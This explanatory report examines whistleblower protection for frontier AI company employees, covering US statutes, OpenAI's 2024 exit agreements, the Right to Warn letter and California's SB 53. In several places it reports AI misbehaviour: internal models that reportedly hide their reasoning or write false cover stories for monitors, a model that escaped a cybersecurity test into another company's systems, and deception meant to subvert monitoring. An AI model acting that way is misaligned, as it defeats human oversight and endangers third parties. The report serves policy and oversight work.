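# Whistleblower protection for AI company employees as a way for governments to learn about frontier AI risks

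## Why governments depend on insiders, and how whistleblower law works

Whistleblower protection is the part of employment law that forbids employers from punishing workers who report wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. A report covered by the law is called a protected disclosure. Punishing a worker for making one is called retaliation, which can be a firing, a demotion, a threat or a subtler harm. American legislators have written such rules for nuclear plants, airlines, banks and the civil service. Since 2024 they have been working on similar rules for frontier AI companies, the few firms that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

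The main reason to protect AI whistleblowers is that they can give governments information. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide for lawmakers from the Institute for Law & AI, describes an AI whistleblower law as "essentially an information-gathering authority", and one that places little burden on companies. Companies don't have to file anything or admit inspectors, only refrain from punishing staff who talk to the authorities.

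### What employees see before officials do

Employees work with models that nobody outside the company has used. Citing more than two dozen sources, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far stronger than their public ones, and that people inside were arguing over whether to release the next ones or even train them. According to those sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people who monitor it. Both companies responded that they had taken precautions. The sources were anonymous, but the stronger models almost certainly exist, since both companies have publicized mathematics done with them.

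Test results also stay inside the company. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a routine safety evaluation in which a new model, after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets a model past its safeguards), plans cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure. The company is under pressure to release the model, so it adds safeguards that its own staff think are flimsy and misdescribes the results in public, and nobody outside could tell.

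Governments can learn about some incidents from outsiders, but only a company's staff see others. In July 2026 an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. As the victim, Hugging Face could have reported the escape, but if the model had never left OpenAI's own network, only OpenAI's staff would have witnessed it.

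Governments also depend on insiders to learn when a company departs from its published safety policies. A company may publicly promise to test its models carefully, but only the testers know whether they had time to do it. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* gives the example of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model whose rushed testing came to light because employees went to the press.

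Officials have other sources, chiefly the reports that companies file under laws such as California's SB 53 and the tests that external evaluators run with a developer's permission. Both depend on the companies, which hold much of the relevant expertise, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). An employee can tell an official that a company's report is false. Even agencies with investigators and subpoenas rely on such people. According to Justice Department figures cited by Luskin, whistleblower tips led to nearly $53 billion in civil fraud recoveries between 1987 and 2023, about 70% of the total.

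### Why protection needs a law

Employment in most of the United States is "at will", meaning that an employer may fire a worker without giving a reason and the worker may leave just as freely. Even firing someone for a bad reason is legal unless a law forbids that reason, as anti-discrimination law does with race or religion. Whistleblower protection is another such exception, so it exists only where the law creates it.

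The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after a vast accounting fraud. Its outside lawyers had advised company officials that the law at the time did not generally forbid efforts to quiet whistleblowers, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014). Congress responded to the scandal with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

Judges in many states have also created an exception that protects some whistleblowers. An employer may not fire someone for a reason that violates a clearly established "public policy", and firing someone for reporting a public danger often counts. But according to the Institute for Law & AI, whether the exception applies depends so much on the court and the facts that even a good lawyer struggles to predict it. The exception is therefore not much help to an employee deciding now whether to write to an official.

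Insiders have reason to fear retaliation. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that 57% to 67% of the whistleblowers in its sample suffered retaliation, and that fear of it had weighed against speaking up in more than 40% of cases. The sample is small. It also includes only people who spoke up, so it probably understates how much fear deters insiders.

### The questions inside a whistleblower statute

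A whistleblower statute is easiest to understand as a series of questions a lawyer would ask a worker seeking advice. One unfavorable answer is usually enough to lose the protection.

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code is the most important whistleblower statute for AI workers because most frontier developers have their headquarters in California. It covers employees in every industry but leaves out contractors, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. AI companies often hire contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). If an employee and a contractor found the same flaw in a model, the law might protect only the employee.

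*What did you report?* Nearly every statute covers violations of law. Some also cover serious dangers. Very few cover an employer that breaks its own promises, and the people who complained about GPT-4o's testing were mostly describing a broken promise. Luskin wants Congress to add breaches of internal safety protocols to the pending federal bill for this reason. (SB 53 has since gone some of the way, by binding the largest developers to the safety frameworks they publish.)

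Legal protection also depends on whom the worker tells. Sarbanes-Oxley, as reproduced in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, covers reports to federal regulators and law enforcement, members and committees of Congress, and anyone inside the company with authority over the worker or power to investigate. California's list is similar, and neither includes journalists. Any current employee who spoke to Mills about unreleased models therefore made a disclosure that these statutes do not protect, and officials who read the story learned of the problem when the public did.

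A worker does not have to be certain to be protected. Sarbanes-Oxley protects a worker who "reasonably believes" that the conduct is unlawful, so a court looks at what the worker knew at the time and whether someone with the same training and facts could have reached the same conclusion. Suppose an evaluator reads logs in which a model seems to fake its reasoning, and reports it to an agency under a statute that covers dangers. A colleague later traces the pattern to a bug in the logging software. The report was wrong, but the evaluator is still protected. A few laws use the looser test of good faith, which depends mainly on whether the worker was honest.

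Under Sarbanes-Oxley an employer may not "discharge, demote, suspend, threaten, harass, or in any other manner discriminate" against a worker because of the worker's report. This ban doesn't cover pressure applied before anyone has reported anything. In 2024, for example, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to criticise the company or lose their vested equity, meaning shares or share-like units they had already earned. Congress closed this gap in Sarbanes-Oxley with a separate clause under which no agreement can waive the worker's rights. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, also has a rule against contracts that impede reports to it.

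Employers control the files and seldom write down a bad motive, so Congress split the burden of proof between worker and employer. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2024) explains that the worker must first show that the report was a contributing factor in the firing, meaning that it played some part. The employer then escapes liability only if it shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the worker anyway. That is a much higher bar than the "more likely than not" standard of ordinary civil cases. Trevor Murray, a strategist at the bank UBS, won a jury verdict under these rules, but an appeals court threw it out because the trial judge had not told the jury to look for retaliatory intent. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a worker need not prove retaliatory intent.

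In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the firing had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, take the case to show that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation. That seems a little too pessimistic for a worker covered by a statute that splits the burden of proof. The timing would help her meet her initial burden, and the company would then need strong evidence for its own account. She might have more trouble showing, before that, that her objection to a possibly lawful product was a protected disclosure.

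California puts the same heavy burden on employers under one of its whistleblower statutes, according to the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, is less generous to workers. Zuckerman Law, another firm, says that a worker suing under it must show that the firing would not have happened without the report. But Morrison Foerster lists Dodd-Frank among the contributing-factor statutes. The firms probably disagree because the Act contains more than one anti-retaliation provision.

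A whistleblower who wins a retaliation case under Sarbanes-Oxley gets their old job back with the same seniority, back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. Dodd-Frank doubles the back pay. Some statutes also offer rewards to people whose information proves useful. Bullock and Arnold report that the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since its programme began in 2012.

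No such reward exists for warnings about AI as such, and the public penalties for retaliation are small. California can fine an employer up to $10,000. SB 53 counts a frontier developer as "large" once its yearly revenue passes $500 million, and a company of that size takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. A worker's suit for damages is a more serious threat to the company, but it is slow. A Sarbanes-Oxley complaint goes first to the Labor Department, and the worker can move it to a federal court only if the department has reached no final decision after 180 days. A company can train and release a model in that time. The remedy therefore does little about the danger that prompted the report, and it is useful to a government mostly for its effect on other employees who are deciding whether to speak.

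### The American patchwork

No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. Congress has instead passed protections for particular industries and subjects, usually after something went wrong. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers federal employees, and *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts whistleblower protections in more than fifty other federal statutes. Railway and food processing workers have their own protections, but AI workers do not.

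The 1989 Act covers a broad range of subjects. Under the U.S. Code, a civil servant may report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, gross waste or abuse of authority. A civil servant may also report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if no one has broken a rule. A civil servant who tested a model for a federal agency could therefore use the Act to warn of a danger that broke no law, but the engineer who built the model could not.

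Some engineers may be covered because their company works for the government. Congress extended similar protection, including the danger standard, to employees of federal contractors in a defence act for 2013, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) explains. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote for the state's governor, also notes that public-sector protections may sometimes reach private employees when the government buys AI from their company. It is unclear how far this would help someone whose worry was about a model in general and had little to do with the government's contract.

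Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank deal with financial wrongdoing. Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of companies with publicly traded securities, which until recently excluded companies that specialize in AI. SpaceX, which owns the Grok developer xAI, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). As worded, the statute now protects their employees, but only when they report fraud or securities violations. An employee who believes the company told investors a model had passed a test it failed has a plausible claim, but one who believes that a model is dangerous and that the company has admitted this in its filings does not.

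State law fills some of the remaining gaps, but most states protect only reports of illegal acts. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception, but Illinois also protects any employee who believes in good faith that an employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to health or safety. California, where most of the relevant employees work, is among the states that protect only reports of illegal acts, apart from what SB 53 has added.

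### Dangers that break no law

In an example from the Institute for Law & AI's guide, internal testing shows that a model, with some jailbreaking, gives very effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases it anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests tells the government. Section 1102.5 does not protect that employee unless the release broke some law or regulation.

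Bullock and Arnold reach a similar conclusion about their imagined cyberattack model. After a disaster, a prosecutor might well win a conviction, because American criminal law contains some very broad offences, but nobody could assure the employee of that beforehand. Bullock and Arnold compare this to the legal uncertainty over Napster, the file-sharing service launched in 1999, whose imitators were still in court over their legality in 2005. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already raised the same problem in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections dealt with illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

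The gap is a problem for a government that wants early warning, because a danger is often lawful until the harm occurs. Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and told a government body. After the break-in, an employee could much more easily have framed a report as one of lawbreaking, but the report would have been much less useful.

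Trade-secret law has the same limit. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who hands over test results about a danger that breaks no law risks being sued as well as fired.

Lawmakers have decent reasons to be cautious about closing the gap completely. If the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could acquire a rival's secrets by hiring one of its engineers, and a public warning about a dangerous capability might teach others how to reproduce it. The Institute for Law & AI proposes protecting a broad range of reports but, where secrecy is a concern, only if workers make them to a designated government office.

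A danger standard is harder to word. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* warns that a "substantial and specific" danger may be difficult to prove because experts disagree widely about how likely the worst AI outcomes are. Bullock and Arnold favour the standard but accept that it will probably exclude fears of highly speculative future harm. SB 53 lets a limited group of employees report certain catastrophic risks without pointing to a broken law. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect warnings of any "substantial and specific" danger, was still pending in early November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

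## OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024

A contract can keep employees from reporting a concern in the first place, before whistleblower law can help them. The best-documented example in the AI industry is the paperwork that OpenAI gave departing employees until the spring of 2024.

### The exit papers

OpenAI paid its employees partly in units, a share-like stake that they held through a separate company. According to Vox, which first reported on the exit agreements, equity often made up most of an employee's expected earnings. People assumed that the company could not take back vested equity, just as it could not take back salary it had already paid.

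In the version of its exit letter that Vox published, OpenAI (2024) told employees who resigned to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days to keep their vested units, which they had already earned. A release of claims is usually a promise not to sue over the job that has just ended. OpenAI's document, the General Release, also restricted what the person could say, with no end date. It became void if they did not sign within seven days, so in practice they had a week to decide.

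Some departing employees asked for more than seven days to sign. A company representative told one of them that the deadline stood, and warned another that not signing "could impact your equity". Most people didn't hold out, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the leaked papers in *OpenAI Fallout* (2024), notes that OpenAI extended the deadline for those who did.

After one former employee refused the first version and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead threatened to exclude him from future "tender events". Because OpenAI was a private company, its employees could not sell their units on a stock exchange. They could sell only when the company organised a sale, called a tender offer. Someone excluded from every tender offer still owns the units but may have no way to turn them into money. The holding company's founding documents, which chief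 executive Sam Altman had signed in April 2023, gave the company complete discretion over who could sell.

### Confidentiality, non-disparagement and contact with officials

People often call the whole package an NDA, which blurs three separate restrictions.

The confidentiality clause barred former employees from disclosing "proprietary information" without written consent from the chief operating officer. This included trade secrets, computer programs, staffing, practices and policies. Most technology companies have a similar rule, and OpenAI's staff had already signed one when they joined. Unusually, another clause made the General Release itself secret. Employees could discuss its terms only with a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, and were liable if any of them told someone else.

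The non-disparagement clause barred the employee from making "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements to any third party in a way calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The ban also protected the company's officers, directors and investors. It made no exception for statements that were true or relied only on public facts.

The release allowed more contact with officials than its reputation suggests. Under its terms, employees could still file charges with state or federal agencies and give them information. But they gave up any money that might result, and had to tell OpenAI's human resources department promptly about any official order to disclose information. OpenAI would therefore probably have found out if an agency ordered a former employee to talk about the company.

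Suppose a former safety tester believes that OpenAI launched a model after too little testing. The confidentiality clause stops her from publishing the test results, and she may breach the non-disparagement clause even if she only writes that the company's published safety report looks thin. The release lets her write to a federal agency, but this exception applies only to the release itself, and her older confidentiality agreement is still in force. Before sending an agency anything the company considers confidential, she would have to check, probably with a lawyer, whether the older agreement also has an exception for agencies.

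If an employee breached the agreement, OpenAI could claim damages, take back the equity and recover its legal fees. The employee also waived any whistleblowing claims over past events, as far as the law allowed. Disputes went to a private arbitrator, with the employee paying half the cost, so a court would normally never have seen the contract.

### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's reversal

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned as a researcher at OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. His equity was reportedly worth nearly $2 million and, according to Mowshowitz's earlier post *OpenAI Exodus* (2024), made up 85% of his family's net worth.

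Because he refused to sign, he could criticise the company and tell people that the General Release existed, which those who had signed could not do. The confidentiality agreement still barred him from describing what he had seen at work.

Vox published its first article on the agreements on 17 May 2024. Altman apologised the next day, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then published the documents. Kwon had signed the letter that demanded a release within 60 days, and Altman had signed the founding documents that allowed the company to cancel equity. Executives do sign papers they haven't read closely, but the timing in OpenAI's account is also a problem. Mowshowitz says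 that the company dated its discovery of the problem to February and was still sending out papers with the old language as late as 29 April.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees, in a memo seen by CNBC, that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not the person had signed an exit agreement. OpenAI also said it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from existing ones, except where the clause was mutual, meaning OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company had released "a majority" of past employees.

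If the company kept its word, Kokotajlo never lost his equity. He could not have known that when he refused.

OpenAI told some people that it was releasing them from the non-disparagement clause and told others only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Mowshowitz doubted that either message was legally binding, since the contract could be changed only in a document that both sides signed. He also noted that the memo did not mention tender offers. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that it didn't expect this to change, but it stopped short of promising that.

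After OpenAI released one former employee from his non-disparagement agreement, he wanted to announce this publicly but realised that he was still forbidden to mention the agreement. He wrote to human resources and got permission, as he described in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024). That post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed such agreements. At that point only five had publicly confirmed their release.

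The post also listed former OpenAI staff who had taken senior jobs at the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes, and asked whether any of them were still bound by exit agreements. Some people on the original list replied that they had never signed one. Another commenter doubted that officials would feel constrained in their government work. Even so, a government that hires people from AI companies to evaluate those companies should want to know what agreements they have signed.

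### Silence without enforcement

OpenAI might well have lost in court if it had tried to enforce the agreements. A contract normally requires each side to give something new, and the company was offering only what people had already earned. A commenter on *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* made this argument, calling the agreement "completely unenforceable", and said nobody would expect a general release to contain a lifelong ban on criticism. The commenter had not seen the contracts, but a former employee who had signed one reported later receiving legal advice that also suggested it was unenforceable.

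An exit agreement may keep former employees silent even if it is unenforceable, because a person with a week to decide and most of their savings at stake is unlikely to challenge it. The OpenAI agreement was also secret, so those who signed could not easily discuss it with others or ask for help in public. As far as anyone knows, OpenAI never cancelled any units, yet the arrangement lasted about five years by Kwon's account.

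It is unclear how much criticism the non-disparagement clause suppressed. The former employee with the later legal advice, by then at METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote that fear of losing money had never affected any of their decisions. They had cared more about having a reputation for keeping agreements, and had assumed that reasonable, factual criticism was allowed. They thought that ordinary confidentiality limited criticism more than the clause did, because it covers anything a person saw at work, and that the companies' informal power over careers and collaborations did too. OpenAI's reversal left ordinary confidentiality in place.

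This is the view of only one person, who had sold all their equity. It still suggests that a law banning non-disparagement clauses would help critics in public debate more than it would help a government, which needs the confidential facts.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of its 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

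The signatories started from an imbalance of information. AI companies know a great deal about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, and in 2024 they had only weak duties to tell governments any of it. Employees could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements left them free to complain only to the company that might be causing the problem. Whistleblower law, with its focus on illegal acts, was not much help. They asked the companies for four commitments:

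1. Make no agreement that forbids criticism about risks, and do not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. Set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. Let current and former staff raise concerns with the public and with those same bodies, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

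The fourth demand is the hardest for a company to accept, because each employee would judge for themselves whether the other processes had failed. An employee might misjudge, or might publish details that help someone misuse a model. The signatories partly addressed this by agreeing that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should use the anonymous process first once an adequate one existed. The fourth demand partly serves to press companies to create that process, and a company with a trustworthy channel to regulators would have much less to fear from the demand.

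According to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*, OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, question sessions with the board and office hours with its leaders. These channels are all inside the company, so they don't answer the request for a route to regulators. But no American regulator was then responsible for acting on a warning about a dangerous but lawful model.

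The letter listed risks from deeper inequality to human extinction but described no incident, test result or particular model. The newsletter Platformer headlined its article on the subject *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* A reader of Mowshowitz's post on the exit papers had similarly complained that Kokotajlo had shared little about safety that the world needed to know, and that most of the criticism concerned the agreements.

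That complaint does not settle much, because everyone involved was still bound by confidentiality and would have had to leave out anything alarming they had seen. The most specific safety claim, that testing of GPT-4o was rushed, came in July, after the model's release. Nothing that has emerged shows that the agreements kept a particular dangerous capability or incident from officials, though they could have done so.

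### The complaint to the SEC

In a letter dated 1 July 2024, about six weeks after Vox's first article, one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission to have the agency investigate the contracts. The Washington Post made the letter public on 13 July. Senator Chuck Grassley's office, which had received a copy from whistleblowers, shared it with the Associated Press.

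Although the complaint concerned AI safety, it fell under Rule 21F-17(a), which the SEC adopted under the Dodd-Frank Act. The rule forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC therefore does not have to show that the contract would have been enforceable in court or that it silenced anybody. The rule also applies to private companies.

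Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) announced the case on behalf of the whistleblowers' lawyers. They made four objections:

- The non-disparagement clauses had no exemption for reports to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements themselves secret.
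- Staff gave up the rewards that Congress had created to encourage reports.

The General Release that Vox published supports some of these allegations better than others. It explicitly includes the waiver of rewards and the secrecy requirement. The consent requirement also appears, but next to a sentence that permits people to give information to any agency. A lawyer for OpenAI would have relied on that sentence. The whistleblowers' lawyers could have answered that an ordinary employee would take the confidentiality clause literally. They had also attached other OpenAI agreements to the complaint, and those may have been worse. According to Whistleblower Network News, they also invoked the Defend Trade Secrets Act and a criminal provision of Sarbanes-Oxley.

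OpenAI had already promised to change its contracts by then, but earlier cases suggested that this might not be enough to avoid a penalty. In 2015 the SEC penalised the engineering company KBR for a confidentiality statement that predated Dodd-Frank, even though KBR agreed to fix the wording and contact the people who had signed it. In January 2024 a J.P. Morgan business paid $18 million over agreements that restricted its clients.

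OpenAI told the Washington Post, in a statement reproduced in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures. Later in July, several senators asked the company for information about its safety work. On 1 August, after his staff had spoken to OpenAI's twice, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman asking whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many employees since 2023 had asked for permission to disclose information to federal authorities and what the company had decided, and how many SEC investigations it had faced. He asked for answers by 15 August.

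The question about permission was the most pointed. If employees had asked and OpenAI had refused, the refusals would have shown investigators what the employees wanted to report. If nobody had asked, there may have been nothing to report, or people may have been afraid to ask.

The SEC does not usually announce its investigations, so outsiders have little way to judge how far it pursued the complaint. The visible effects are that OpenAI changed its paperwork and that, in Congress, Grassley later sponsored the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would prevent any agreement from waiving a worker's rights. Officials learned from the complaint that the contracts existed and what was in them, but only some five years after OpenAI began tying them to equity, and after the press had published the most important documents.

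### Trade-secret immunity

An employee who persuades the SEC that a contract is illegal may still face claims for disclosing confidential material. The Defend Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)) addresses part of this problem by granting immunity under federal and state trade-secret law for confidential reports of suspected violations of law. The immunity also covers trade secrets disclosed in a lawsuit if the person files them under seal. Contractors and consultants have the same immunity as employees, which is more protection than California's general whistleblower statute gives them.

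Employers must mention the immunity in any contract that governs a worker's use of confidential information, or refer the worker to a policy that mentions it. An employer that does neither cannot collect extra damages or legal fees if it later sues that worker under the Act.

An evaluator might find that a model can plan serious cyberattacks, even though the company breaks no rule by releasing it. If she sends her test results to a federal official in confidence, she has no immunity, because she does not suspect a violation of law.

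She would be better off if she suspected that the company had lied to investors about the same tests, because she could then send the official the same file to report that suspicion. The statute requires only a "suspected" violation, so her suspicion could turn out to be wrong. A careful lawyer would therefore look hard for a law that the company might have broken, such as the ban on deceptive advertising. New AI laws make such a law easier to find. When a state requires a developer to follow its own published safety rules, breaching those rules becomes a violation that an employee can suspect, which extends the federal immunity to more disclosures without any action by Congress.

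The immunity also does not stop an employer from firing the employee. It covers only liability under trade-secret law, so a company might still sue for breach of a confidentiality contract. The employee would then have to argue that a court should not enforce such a contract against a report to the government. Many courts would probably agree, but an employee about to send a file could not be sure of that.

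### Company policies after 2024

In October 2024 OpenAI (2024) published its Raising Concerns Policy, which told staff that they had a responsibility to report misconduct. It had launched an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April, when it was still sending out the old exit papers. In a post about the policy, OpenAI said that its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and that some issues may also go to the board's audit committee. Staff still could not reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures. At the time, the law seldom protected disclosures about dangers that were not illegal.

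A later version of the OpenAI policy has separate headings for AI safety concerns, reports to outside bodies and a ban on retaliation.

Other companies were slower to publish whistleblowing policies. *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral had no public policies and that no major AI company published data on how well its channels worked. When the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) collected companies' own answers late that year, OpenAI pointed to its public policy, xAI and Anthropic said they had policies but kept them private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. Anthropic has since made changes, and Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* describes OpenAI's update as following similar steps by Anthropic.

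An Anthropic co-founder acknowledged in 2024 that his company had also routinely put non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements. He said that Anthropic was removing them, would not enforce them against people with safety concerns, and had never tied them to vested equity. A lawyer who drafts such contracts defended the clauses to Mowshowitz as normal for people who receive equity, but thought a seven-day deadline was indefensible.

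The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports insiders at AI companies, also notes that internal policies, even published ones, don't usually create rights that an employee can enforce, because standard American contracts preserve the employer's freedom to fire at will. It cites research that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal law. Because most people complain to their employer first, that figure does not show that reporting internally is more dangerous than going to an official.

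There is little evidence on whether staff trust these channels, though the question is important. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI company employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' policies. The claim is plausible but hard to weigh, because AIWI gives no percentage or sample size and campaigns on the issue. A proper survey would be cheap, and companies could run one themselves.

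Even if everybody trusted a company's internal channel, warnings sent through it would reach only the company's management or board. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel for some of their staff, but officials learn of a report made there only if the employee or the company tells them.

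## California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires frontier AI companies that do business in California to report on their own risks, and it protects some of their employees who become whistleblowers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The whistleblower provisions, which make up a little under a quarter of the text, build on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which already protected AI company employees who reported lawbreaking.

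### What section 1102.5 already covered

*Section 1102.5* of the California Labor Code (2024) bars employers from punishing an employee for telling a government agency about something the employee has reasonable cause to believe violates a state or federal statute, or a local, state or federal regulation. It also protects employees who report to a manager, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem.

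The section protects safety staff even when reporting problems is part of their job, so a company can't argue that a tester who wrote a critical memo was only doing her work. It forbids employers to punish someone they suspect is about to report, or someone who refuses to do something illegal. It also protects a whistleblower's relatives, which matters in the San Francisco Bay Area because, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, both members of a couple often work in AI.

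Trade secrets are a weak point, because section 1102.5 does not restrict how an employer treats an employee who breaches the confidentiality of trade secret information. An employee who tells an agency in general terms that her company skipped a test is therefore better protected than one who attaches test results, although the agency would learn more from the results. The federal trade-secret immunity might protect the second employee from a lawsuit over the disclosure, but it would not protect her from being fired.

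The bigger gap is that section 1102.5 does not protect an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 narrows this gap by giving companies new legal duties, and any employee may report a breach of them. It also lets a smaller group of employees report certain dangers even when the company has broken no law.

### New duties, and new violations to report

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. For a potential whistleblower, the most important duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) are these:

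- Large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework", which describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and must then comply with it.
- When they release a new model, large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.
- Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates disaster response, summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.
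- All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.
- No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, except in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

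Because these duties are now state law, section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach of them, whatever the employee's job. Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical employee whose company publicly misdescribes a dangerous test result. Before SB 53, her protection would have depended on whether some broad criminal offence applied. Now she needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company made a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. She can report it to the authorities but still can't correct the statement in public.

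The duty to follow the framework is useful to employees only if the framework contains definite promises. SB 53 requires a framework to cover ten topics, including cybersecurity, the use of outside evaluators, and models that get around human oversight, but it sets no minimum standard for any of them. Employees can report a skipped outside test if their company promised one before every release, but probably not if it promised only to consider outside testing. A company can also lawfully weaken a promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, so for up to a month the published version may not show whether a skipped test was a breach.

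### Critical safety incidents

Companies must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

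Only the duty to report deception applies before anyone has suffered harm, which makes it the most promising of the four for early warning. Mills's sources described internal models that write false cover stories for the people monitoring them. If a model did this in ordinary use and the added risk was large enough, its developer would have 15 days to tell the state. Any employee with reasonable cause to believe the developer had not done so could report the failure, which would also inform officials of the deception.

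An employee may not know whether the company has filed a report. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this gives companies a reason to tell their staff when they file one, to avoid unnecessary calls to the authorities.

### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

Section 1102.5 would not protect a tester who told the attorney general that her company had lawfully released a model that helps people make biological weapons. Section 1107.1, the core of SB 53's whistleblower chapter, would protect her if she were a covered employee, meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

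She must be reporting a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a risk, both foreseeable and material, that the way a frontier developer builds, stores, uses or releases a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property losses or damage of more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

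- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
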